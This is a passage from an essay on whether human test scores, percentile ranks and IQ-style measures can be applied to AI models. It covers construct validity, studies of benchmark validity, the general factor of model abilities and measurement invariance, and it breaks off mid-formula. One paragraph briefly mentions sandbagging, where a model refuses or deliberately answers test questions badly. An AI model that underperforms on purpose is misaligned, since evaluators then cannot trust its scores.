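The scale of human ranks ends with the best living person at a task, whose rank of 1 in 8.3 billion converts to a z-score of 6.33 and an IQ of 195. A system slightly better than this person and a system vastly better both outscore 100% of people, so both are "Superhuman" in the Google DeepMind levels by Morris and colleagues.

Chess engines passed this point long ago. As Lewis says, the best ones would never lose to a person, even over thousands of games, so their results against people can't be used to rank them. When engines play each other from the normal starting position, they make so few clear mistakes that they nearly always draw, so those games don't help much either. Tournament organisers therefore start the games from positions where one side already has an advantage. Lewis wonders whether these games measure another part of chess skill or are no longer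 really chess.

AI systems have now passed it in parts of mathematics as well. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof is correct.

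The olympiad method doesn't work here because no one had proved the hypothesis before, and a rarity of zero in 8.3 billion doesn't convert to any IQ. This evidence also doesn't justify ranking Claude alone above all mathematicians, since a mathematician worked with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Solving a problem from one prompt and solving a much harder one with months of expert help are very different abilities, but human ranks can't distinguish them if no person had solved either problem.

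Mathematicians can still compare such results by what they prove, without using human percentiles. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November.

*What AI scores* also describes a test for systems that no human can match. The system would write questions that experts can't answer, even with search engines and other AI models, but whose answers people can easily check. One commenter objected that such questions are easy to make if the author starts from the answer. Another gave the example of a hash function, which turns any text into a code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. An ordinary computer could pass the test by picking a random text and publishing its code as the question,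 without being good at mathematics. A stricter version might require that another AI system can find the answers. That would rule out hash questions, but passing would still not show how far the system had surpassed the experts.

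## Whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine

A model's rank on a law exam is only a rank on that exam, even if the norm group is the right one and the rank isn't too extreme to measure. Treating it as a rank in legal ability assumes that the model, like a human candidate, answers correctly because it knows the law and can reason about it. Psychologists have argued for decades about how to check such assumptions.

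### What makes a test valid

The problem is hardest when there is nothing to check the score against. For example, nobody can look up how anxious a person really is to check their score on an anxiety questionnaire. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed treating a construct as part of a theory that makes many predictions. They called the theory's system of laws a *nomological network*. As far as anyone can tell, a test measures the construct if its scores behave as the network predicts.

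Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a questionnaire whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. They imagine further studies in which the scores correlate 0.45 with how tense a student seems to his fraternity brothers, and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher on average than patients with depression, who score higher than healthy people. Career goals and social class make almost no difference to the scores. This pattern should appear if the questionnaire measures anxiety rather than ambition. Each successful prediction makes it more likely that the questionnaire measures anxiety, though together they don't prove it.

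Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American test maker ETS, later extended this approach to all testing. Psychologists had distinguished several kinds of validity, such as whether a test predicts grades and whether it covers the syllabus. Messick treated them all as evidence for a single judgment about what the scores mean and how people should use them, and he included the consequences of that use in the judgment. The two main threats to validity he identified were that a test can miss part of what it is meant to measure and that its scores can depend on something else, as when long-winded questions turn a maths test partly into a reading test. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) reports that the American professional standards for testing also tie validity to the proposed use of the scores.

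Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlation is not enough, since people's heights and weights correlate at about 0.8, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. On this view, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has collected evidence for it.

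In practice the two sides would look for much the same evidence, but the causal definition helps when thinking about AI. If two people get different scores on a law exam, the main cause may well be a difference in legal ability. If a person and a model get different scores, the cause could be that the model has already seen the questions. The exam would then be valid for comparing people with each other but not with the model.

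### From exam answers to legal work

Michael Kane, another validity theorist, asks testers to write down every inference between the answers and the claim they want to make, and to evaluate each one. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer, describes inferences from a performance to a score, from the score to performance across everything the test is supposed to cover, and from there to real life. For an AI system, it helps to make the ability a separate step, so that the inferences go from the answers to a score, from the score to an ability, from the ability to other tasks, and from those tasks to work in the world.

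Examiners justify the scores they give people by selecting and training graders and checking that the graders agree. Software often grades a model's answers by comparing them with a fixed label, so a right answer in the wrong format can count as wrong. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared some of its model rankings with those of an earlier project. On ten benchmarks the rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, where models wrote free answers that had to match a label, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because the earlier project had shown the models worked examples from which they could learn the format. Only three models were in both datasets, so neither figure is precise.

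Inferring an ability from a score can go wrong in more ways. Examiners keep the questions secret, and a candidate who practises on old papers usually learns some law. Cronbach and Meehl pass on the rule that a test can still be a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but is a poor one if coaching improves only the scores. The same rule applies to training a model. Practice on thousands of contracts doesn't make the test invalid if the model then reads unfamiliar contracts better, but memorising the exam's answers does. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that models can get unrealistically high scores when benchmark questions were in their training data. Testers can rule this out by writing new questions, as the setters of the mathematical olympiad do every year.

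Models can also be sensitive to wording in ways that people aren't. An examiner has no reason to ask the same question in five phrasings, because a candidate who understands it will probably answer all five correctly. Kearns cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. Newer models may be less sensitive, but a human exam wouldn't show whether they are.

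A model may recall an answer that a person would have to work out. Examiners can treat a long, correct argument as evidence of reasoning partly because few candidates could have memorised a solution to every problem that might come up, but a model may have read thousands of worked solutions. Recall is not a problem if the test is meant to show knowledge of law, but testers need to separate recall from reasoning if it is meant to show legal reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, suggest testing the required knowledge on its own and adjusting the score for it.

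All of these problems can make a model look more capable than it is. A model can also look less capable, because a low score only indicates low ability if the test-taker was trying. Messick's example was a spelling test that the teacher reads aloud. A child who leaves blanks may be unable to spell the words, but may also be deaf or unmotivated. Bar candidates want to pass, so examiners can mostly assume they are trying. A model might refuse a question or deliberately answer it badly, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. It might also be able to solve a problem but usually fail on a single attempt. Bean and colleagues mention an experiment with repeated trials in which the highest scores came from answers the model was unlikely to produce.

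The next step is from the ability to other tasks. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), from the exam board Cambridge Assessment, separates the tasks that the examiners might have set under the syllabus from the broader range of tasks outside it. People who do well on the first usually do well on much of the second. Bean and colleagues give an example where this might not hold for a model. Contestants on the AIME mathematics contest can't use calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A person who solves such problems could solve them with larger numbers too, given a calculator or some patience. Language models struggled with large numbers, so their contest scores wouldn't have predicted how they did on the harder arithmetic. (A model that can run a calculator program avoids this problem.)

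Using a test to predict how someone will do real work is risky even for people, but examiners can leave out whatever nearly every candidate can be trusted to do. They don't need to check whether would-be lawyers invent court cases, because very few would, and people would consider a lawyer who did so incompetent or dishonest whatever their exam score. A model can score well and still invent cases, and an exam that doesn't check citations won't detect this. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated.

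### What benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks support these inferences. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 articles, and screening by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

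| What the article does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark is supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence for the benchmark's construct validity | 53.4% |
| Takes questions from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

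Nearly every article had a weakness. Of the definitions, 47.8% were for terms whose meaning people dispute, such as "harmlessness". The 53.4% figure is fairly generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

These percentages are approximate. A second reviewer read a random sample of 46 articles and agreed only moderately with the first, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A benchmark that lacks an argument for its validity isn't necessarily invalid, since its questions might still be excellent.

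To test the benchmarks, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 of them, then dropped eight that had formatting problems or barely distinguished between models. They predicted that two reasoning benchmarks would rank the models similarly, and that a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark would agree less. Cronbach and Meehl had recommended this kind of prediction.

The reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with the knowledge benchmarks as they did with each other. The researchers also tried to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. Giving each model one ability score for a pair of benchmarks worked almost as well as giving it a separate score for each, even when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge.

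Perhaps many "reasoning" questions can be answered from memory. The benchmarks may also measure two different abilities, with better models having more of both. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, so their result doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in a model. It does mean that a high rank on a reasoning benchmark isn't enough evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular.

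One of their cases is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias that may also measure reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks.

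### The "ontological error"

Sühr and colleagues go further than asking for better evidence. They argue that people who read a model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait make an "ontological error", a mistake about what exists to be measured. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. If the monitor showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. Their argument goes roughly like this:

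1. A psychological test is more than a list of questions. Its makers start from a theory of some trait, write questions that should reflect it, try them on a sample from a particular population and keep revising until the answers fit the theory. For the personality test that Sühr and colleagues use as their example, the population is English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.
2. The meaning of a score depends on this work, and a language model doesn't belong to the population.
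3. The trait may not carry over either. Human traits summarise regularities in human behaviour, which people's bodies and social lives have shaped.
4. Scores that look human can have boring explanations. People's average personality scores are often near the middle of the five-point scale. Some of the questions are worded in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer every time can also end up near the middle.
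5. Until someone shows that the test measures the same trait in models, nobody should read a model's score as a measurement of that trait.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is more convincing for personality than for mathematics, since having a body and friends probably matters more to extraversion than to algebra. The fourth hardly applies to tests of ability. Someone who ticks "C" for every question on a four-option exam will get only about a quarter right, and no such habit will produce a correct proof. The researchers' demonstration, in which GPT-4's answers didn't follow the human pattern, also used a personality questionnaire.

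The conclusion follows, but it is about missing evidence, and the term "ontological error" suggests a stronger claim. The heart monitor example is persuasive because everyone knows that robots have no pulse, whereas people disagree about whether a model has mathematical ability. Sühr and colleagues say that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. They also adopt Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity, under which a test could be valid for models before anyone had shown that it was.

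Human tests often lack this evidence for people too. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown, because few researchers test it the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended. If nobody knows what a test measures in people, a percentile rank on it is hard to interpret for both people and models.

The missing evidence may be easier to collect for models than for people. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change the order of the answer options, alter the training data or train a model on the test task, and then measure the effect on the score. These experiments give direct evidence of what causes the scores, which is the difficult part of the causal definition.

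### Stable rankings and claims about tasks

One reply to Sühr and colleagues, which they discuss themselves, is that benchmarks work well without a theory of traits. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt made this case in 2025. Machine learning researchers traditionally train their models on one part of a dataset and compare them on another. They may use any method that improves the result. Hardt argues that this practice has driven much of the field's progress and that its rankings are robust. When other researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same.

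Sühr and colleagues accept that such rankings are useful for tracking progress. But they cite evidence that the rankings are stable only if all the models learned from the same data. They also cite studies in which results on the old and new tests were unrelated or reversed. People and language models learn from very different material, so Hardt's argument gives little reason to expect a ranking that includes both to carry over from one task to another.

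Models can keep the same order on a new version of a test while their human percentiles change. Suppose the best model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the average person answers 85%. On a new version, every model's score drops by ten points and the human average stays at 85%. The best model still ranks first, but its score of 80% is now below the human average.

A more promising reply is that a claim about doing a task doesn't need a hidden trait. Cronbach and Meehl say that when a test is a sample of the work itself, the performance may be "an end in itself". Suppose a law firm picks 200 of its past contracts at random, and a model that hasn't seen the answers finds the risky clause in 190 of them. The firm can expect the model to succeed on about 95% of similar contracts without knowing whether it has "legal ability" or whether it reasons or remembers.

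Cronbach and Meehl also discuss tests that predict performance without resembling the job. An employer may not care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but a block test might still predict something the employer does care about. This kind of test is harder to transfer to machines because the correlation between blocks and job performance comes from human workers. A robot that manipulates blocks perfectly could be useless at the job, so someone would have to measure the correlation again in machines.

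The functional reply applies less well to new tasks. Cronbach and Meehl note that counsellors usually have to predict how a client will behave in situations nobody has studied, so they must rely on a general construct such as anxiety. People who want to know what a model can do outside its tests are in the same position. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, a generally valid benchmark for performance on such problems, although models had probably seen some of them in training. But its makers also described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning", and Bean and colleagues want a clearer account of how solving these problems relates to logical reasoning more broadly.

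## The general factor of intelligence in people and in AI models

People who are good at mathematics are usually also better than average at reading, logic puzzles and even remembering lists of numbers. Because human abilities are correlated, a person's score on one test helps estimate many of their other abilities. Someone who interprets a model's score the same way assumes that the model's abilities are correlated in roughly the same pattern.

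### How one number describes a person

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern now called the *positive manifold*. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures and in dogs, mice and orangutans. Ilić and Gignac (2024) note in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that two mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average in people. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise in perfect step, while 0 would mean that a high score on one test gives no reason to expect a high score on the other.

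To turn this pattern into one number, researchers can look for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. They call this sum the *first principal component*. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the best sum weights them equally, and its share of the variation is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 55%. If the ten tests were unrelated, it would be 10%, the same share that a single test captures. Factor analysis is a closely related method that first sets aside what is specific to each test, such as lucky guesses, and then analyzes what the tests have in common.

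In people, the general factor found by these analyses is called *g*. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). A test's *factor loading* measures how strongly its scores correlate with the factor. A loading of 0.7 means that *g* accounts for 0.7², or about half, of the variation in scores on that test.

Part of the other half reflects more specific abilities. The most widely used model of human abilities, named after the psychologists Cattell, Horn and Carroll, has g at the top and about 16 broad abilities below it. They include reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. Each covers narrower skills. Visual processing, for example, includes rotating a shape in one's head. Two people with the same g can therefore have quite different profiles,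 one stronger with words and the other with shapes.

Psychologists care about g mainly because it predicts outcomes beyond test scores, and Krakauer lists job performance, educational attainment and health. He also cites a comparison in which g factors from separately built sets of tests correlated above 0.95, so the choice of tests doesn't seem to matter much as long as they are varied.

### From one rank to another

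Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.6 and a person ranks 1 in 100,000 on one of them, a z-score of 4.26. If both abilities are normally distributed, the best guess for the person's z-score on the other is

0.6 × 4.26 = 2.56

About one person in 190 scores that high. The person is still very good at the second ability, but more than 500 times less rare. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

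| Correlation | Expected z-score on the second ability | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.13 | 1 in 60 |
| 0.6 | 2.56 | 1 in 190 |
| 0.8 | 3.41 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 0.9 | 3.84 | 1 in 16,000 |

These are averages, and individuals vary a lot around them. At a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation around the expected score is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. So 95% of people who rank 1 in 100,000 on the first ability have a z-score between about 1.0 and 4.1 on the second, which ranges from the top 16% to the top 1 in 50,000. Only about one in 60 of them also ranks 1 in 100,000 on the second.

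Someone who ranks 1 in 100,000 in g itself has an expected z-score of √0.5 × 4.26 = 3.02, or 1 in 780, on a test where g accounts for half of the variation. Their chance of scoring below average on that test is about 1 in 100,000. A very high g therefore nearly rules out doing badly on any ordinary mental test, though it doesn't make someone the best at anything in particular. (Specific disabilities such as dyslexia are exceptions that a normal curve doesn't model well.) Most people probably have this broad ability in mind when they hear that someone is one in 100,000.

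The calculation also assumes that abilities correlate as strongly among very able people as among everyone else, which may not be true. In 1989 the psychologists Detterman and Daniel reported that mental tests correlate most strongly in groups with low IQs. If the correlation were only 0.4 near the top, the best guess for the person in the example would be 1 in 23 instead of 1 in 190.

Evidence of this kind is hard to interpret because selecting able people lowers correlations by itself. If two abilities correlate at 0.6 in the whole population, they correlate at only about 0.41 among people in the top half on one of them, because those people differ less from each other. Ilić and Gignac cite the 1989 paper and a 2022 review for the more modest claim that a general factor appears at every level of ability. Its strength among people as rare as 1 in 100,000 is unknown, since norm samples rarely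 include any.

### Why human abilities go together

Spearman suspected that the correlations between test scores had a single cause, which he called mental energy. Later candidates include the brain's processing speed and a particular network of brain regions. But the correlations don't prove that a single cause exists. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as something in the head that makes people good at tests.

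Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a positive manifold can appear without a general ability. If the mind contains 1,000 small, independent processes and each test draws on a random 500 of them, any two tests share about 250 processes. That is half of what each test uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the figure for real tests.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities that start out unrelated become correlated because each helps the others grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument. In 2016, Kovacs and Conway proposed *process overlap theory*, in which test scores correlate because the tests require overlapping sets of mental processes. Some of these processes, such as controlling one's attention, are involved in so many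 tests that a weakness in one of them lowers a person's scores on almost every test.

We can predict one human score from another without knowing why human abilities correlate, but we need to know why to judge whether an AI model's abilities should correlate in the same way. If human abilities correlate because they help each other grow during childhood, we shouldn't expect the same correlations in AI models, which don't have a childhood.

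### Factor analysis of AI models

Researchers can apply the same statistics to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. An early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, a little higher than in people, but the researchers found three factors instead of one, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and "language modelling", the basic skill of predicting the next word in a text. The three factors accounted for 33%, 17% and 31% of the variation and correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51.

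One result suggests that these abilities do not always improve together. Models that had received extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). The data were limited, because OpenAI had made nine of the 29 models and the company Cohere another eight, many of them the same design in different sizes. The three-factor statistical model also fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

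Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, which remained after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public leaderboard. Scores on the 12 tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. They had expected four broad abilities below a general factor, as in the human hierarchy, but that structure didn't fit the data. A structure with a general factor and one smaller factor, for knowledge and reading together, fitted acceptably. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

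This *model general factor* looks stronger than g, but part of the difference comes from the tests. Nine of the 12 came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none was visual. Human verbal tests also correlate more strongly with each other, at 0.55 to 0.60, than a varied set of tests does. Some of the model tests had over 1,000 questions, more than a person could answer without getting tired, so luck played almost no part in the scores, which raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The researchers also dropped questions on which good models did no better than bad ones, which is normal practice in test construction but makes tests more consistent.

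Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, because the models might have learned the relevant material in training.

### Model size

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, with the steepest gains below about ten billion parameters. Kearns argues that such factors are mostly a proxy for size, and that researchers who think they have found a general ability have rediscovered that bigger models do better.

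Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the tests, and model size explained just under half of the differences between models on that factor. When he built size into the analysis and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

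But another of his results suggests that the curve is the reason. With the S-shaped curve and no information about size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, practically the same as before. An S-shape makes sense for puzzles of different difficulty, because scores on easy ones rise first and level off while scores on hard ones are still near chance. A straight-line analysis fits straight lines to these curves, which can change the factors it finds.

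Removing the effect of size from each score also left most of the positive manifold intact. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level found in people. So size explains part of the manifold, but models of the same size still differ in how well they do across tests. Even if size explained the whole factor, it would be a cause of general ability, and that ability would still be real. Ilić and Gignac compare model size to the density of neurons, which some studies have linked to cognitive ability in people and other animals.

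Kearns's argument is stronger when he questions whether AI models form a population. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the mix of released models changes from month to month. Psychologists can draw a random sample of adults, but it's hard to say what a random sample of language models would be.

### Newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), the largest recent analysis of well-known models, found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a model's ranking in one field is a good guide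 to its ranking in another.

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks. In one of the tests, Raven's matrices, the test-taker sees a grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out what belongs there. When the models saw the grid as an image, their scores were almost unrelated to the benchmark average (a correlation of 0.09). With at most ten models, this could be chance. If it isn't, the models differ sharply from people, for whom Raven's matrices are a standard measure of reasoning and a good indicator of g.

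Part of the general factor in AI models comes from pooling old and new models. If children aged 4 to 14 took a set of tests, the older ones would do better on nearly all of them, and the scores would correlate very strongly even if abilities were unrelated among children of the same age. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering long periods similarly show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

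Krakauer tried to remove this effect. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first principal component captured 90% of the variation. After he subtracted the general improvement over time from each benchmark, it still captured 77%. He then split 22 models into four groups by release date and analysed each group on four benchmarks:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
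|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He reads the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that companies had stopped developing models in the same way. In 2023 they were all training larger models on more data. From late 2024, some trained models to reason at length before answering, which helped more with hard mathematics and science than with recall.

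This may be true, but the groups are far too small to show it. Three models can't produce a first component below 50%. Krakauer also shuffled the scores at random to see what chance alone would produce, and with seven models, about one shuffle in 20 gave a first component of at least 64%. Chance produces such values even more often with four models, so the last row is compatible with no general factor, as well as with a strong one. Krakauer says he can't confirm a second factor in any period.

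The decline from 92% to 80% rests on somewhat better data, but it could be a ceiling effect. By 2024 the best models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks. Scores near the maximum differ mostly by noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks. This would lower the first component's share of the variance even if the models' abilities were as closely related as before.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, for example between knowledge and coding. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a result of the method, because after subtracting each model's overall level, a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks of equal spread, the average correlation has to be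 −1/4, whether or not any trade-off exists. But competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), so there are probably some narrower abilities below the general factor.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component and also a second that barely stood out from chance. Models that scored high on the second, which Epoch named after Anthropic's Claude, were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics than their general level would suggest.

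### The case against an "AI IQ"

One AI safety writer argued in 2023 that AI has no equivalent of g, because nobody had found well-replicated correlations between AI abilities that would let a tester predict some skills from others. The writer also argued that people who say they don't believe in an "AI IQ" still reason as if it existed, for instance when they draw a graph with "capability" on one axis.

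That claim has not held up. Every study above found mostly or entirely positive correlations, in samples ranging from 19 to several thousand models. These correlations also make some prediction possible. Kearns hid the best fifth of models' scores on one kind of puzzle, then predicted them using those models' scores on the other 18 kinds and the weaker models' scores. His average squared error was about a third of the error from using model size alone. The test was fairly easy, because all 19 kinds of puzzle came from the same collection and he already had most models' scores on the hidden kind.

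A second claim holds up better. It was that researchers should be able to predict which abilities a better model will have if AI has a g-factor, but AI abilities have arrived in an order that surprised nearly everyone. Chess and essay writing came before tasks that any child can do. A general factor doesn't help much in predicting this order. Researchers can use it to predict that the next model will probably beat the current one on most benchmarks, but not whether models will master chess before they can reliably count letters, because the correlations would be the same either way. In people, the order is familiar from long experience, so "reads like a ten-year-old" creates many expectations about a person's other abilities. "Dog-level AI" doesn't create similar expectations, since a system could fail at things dogs do easily and still write essays.

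The sceptic was also right that an AI system is often more than one model. Developers add search engines, programs that run code, and other models. Krakauer compares testing such a system without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. Most of the studies above used scores from models working alone, so the general factor they found may not describe the systems people use.

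Some researchers would drop the idea of an underlying intelligence and keep only the breadth. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) imagine engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One tries to give the robot "athletic intelligence", while another just tries to make it play all three games well, which they think is enough. They define generality as a system's expected performance over the tasks it might face, without any claim about what produces it. This avoids the argument about causes, but somebody still has to decide which tasks count and how often each one comes up. For example, a robot that is excellent at handball and hopeless at polo does well if polo is rare.

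### From a model factor to a human rank

Even if AI models had a perfect general factor and a new model were at the top of it, it wouldn't follow that the model has a very high g, or that we could look up how rare such a g is among people.

Three imaginary models take a mathematics test and a visual test. People average 50 on the mathematics test and 60 on the visual one, with a standard deviation of 10 on both.

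| Model | Mathematics | Visual | Mathematics z-score among people | Visual z-score among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1 | −5 |
| B | 60 | 20 | +1 | −4 |
| C | 80 | 30 | +3 | −3 |

Model C is the best at both tests and model A is the worst at both. Scores on the two tests correlate at 1, and a single factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet model C is in the top 1 in 740 of people at mathematics and the bottom 1 in 740 at the visual test. Correlations depend only on how the models differ from each other, so a weakness that all the models share doesn't affect the correlations, though it does lower the models' ranks among people.

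The rule that worked for people therefore fails here. A person with a z-score of 3 in mathematics is probably above average at visual tests, because people who score above the human average in one tend to score above it in the other. Model C belongs to a population with different averages. Its mathematics score still predicts its visual score, but the predicted score is 30 points, far below what nearly all people get.

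The two factors may also have different causes. Models differ in size, training data and when they were built, and none of these differences applies to the adults in a norm sample. Whatever makes one person better than another at most tests may be something that all models have, or that none of them has. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of their tests were hardest for 11 people and for ten models. The order was similar for only two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For the other eight it was unrelated or reversed, and these models tended to do relatively well where people struggled. All ten are older models, and newer ones may be closer to the human pattern. But a strong general factor across models doesn't guarantee that the same things are hard for models and people.

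Researchers use nearly the same name for both factors, which makes them easier to confuse. Krakauer writes G for models and g for people, while Haznitrama and colleagues call general model capability "g". If a hundred weak models joined a leaderboard, every strong model would move up in percentile rank among models, but how it compares with people would not change.

The model general factor can still be useful for finding human ranks. A researcher can use the correlations among models to estimate a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken from its scores on other benchmarks, then compare that estimate with the scores of people who took the same benchmark. This gives a separate human rank for each test. Combining these into a rank in general ability, or even in a few shared skills, as one recent index with human test-takers does, also requires assuming that equal scores reflect equal ability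 in people and in models.

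## Measurement invariance between people and AI models

Equal scores reflect equal ability only under measurement invariance. Psychometricians usually check for this between groups of people, for example to see whether a translated questionnaire still measures the same thing as the original.

### Meredith's definition

Sühr and colleagues use a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. If X is a score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability behind it and g is the test-taker's group, a test is invariant when

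F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F stands for the distribution of scores. The left side is the distribution among members of one group with a given ability, and the right side is the distribution among everyone with that ability. Once a researcher knows a test-taker's ability, learning whether it is a person or a model shouldn't change the score they expect. The groups can still differ in ability. If models are better at maths than people, they will get higher scores on an invariant maths test.

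Nobody can observe ξ, so researchers need a model of how ability turns into scores. The simplest is a straight line for each question or subtest:

X = α + λξ + ε

The intercept α is the expected score of a test-taker whose ability is zero, which researchers usually set at the human average. The loading λ is the number of points that one more unit of ability adds. The residual ε covers everything else, such as luck and skills specific to the question. Suppose α is 50 and λ is 10 for people. A person one unit above average should then score about 60. If models have seen many similar questions in training, their intercept might be 65. A model of average human ability would then score 65, and anyone who used the human values of α and λ would estimate its ability as 1.5 units above average.

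Researchers check these parameters in a fixed order, and each level includes the ones above it:

| Level | What is equal in both groups | What researchers can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: which questions go with which ability | Say that the test divides into the same abilities in both groups |
| Metric | The loadings | Compare how abilities relate to each other, or how much test-takers differ within each group |
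| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts | Compare the groups' average abilities |
| Strict | The spread of the residuals | Treat equal raw scores as equally precise |

Celsius and Kelvin thermometers have metric invariance but not scalar invariance. A rise of five units is the same change in temperature on both, but a reading of 300 means a warm day in kelvins and a temperature hot enough to melt tin in Celsius.

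Human percentiles for AI need at least the scalar level. If the loadings are equal, the gap between two groups' average scores is

(difference in intercepts) + λ × (difference in ability)

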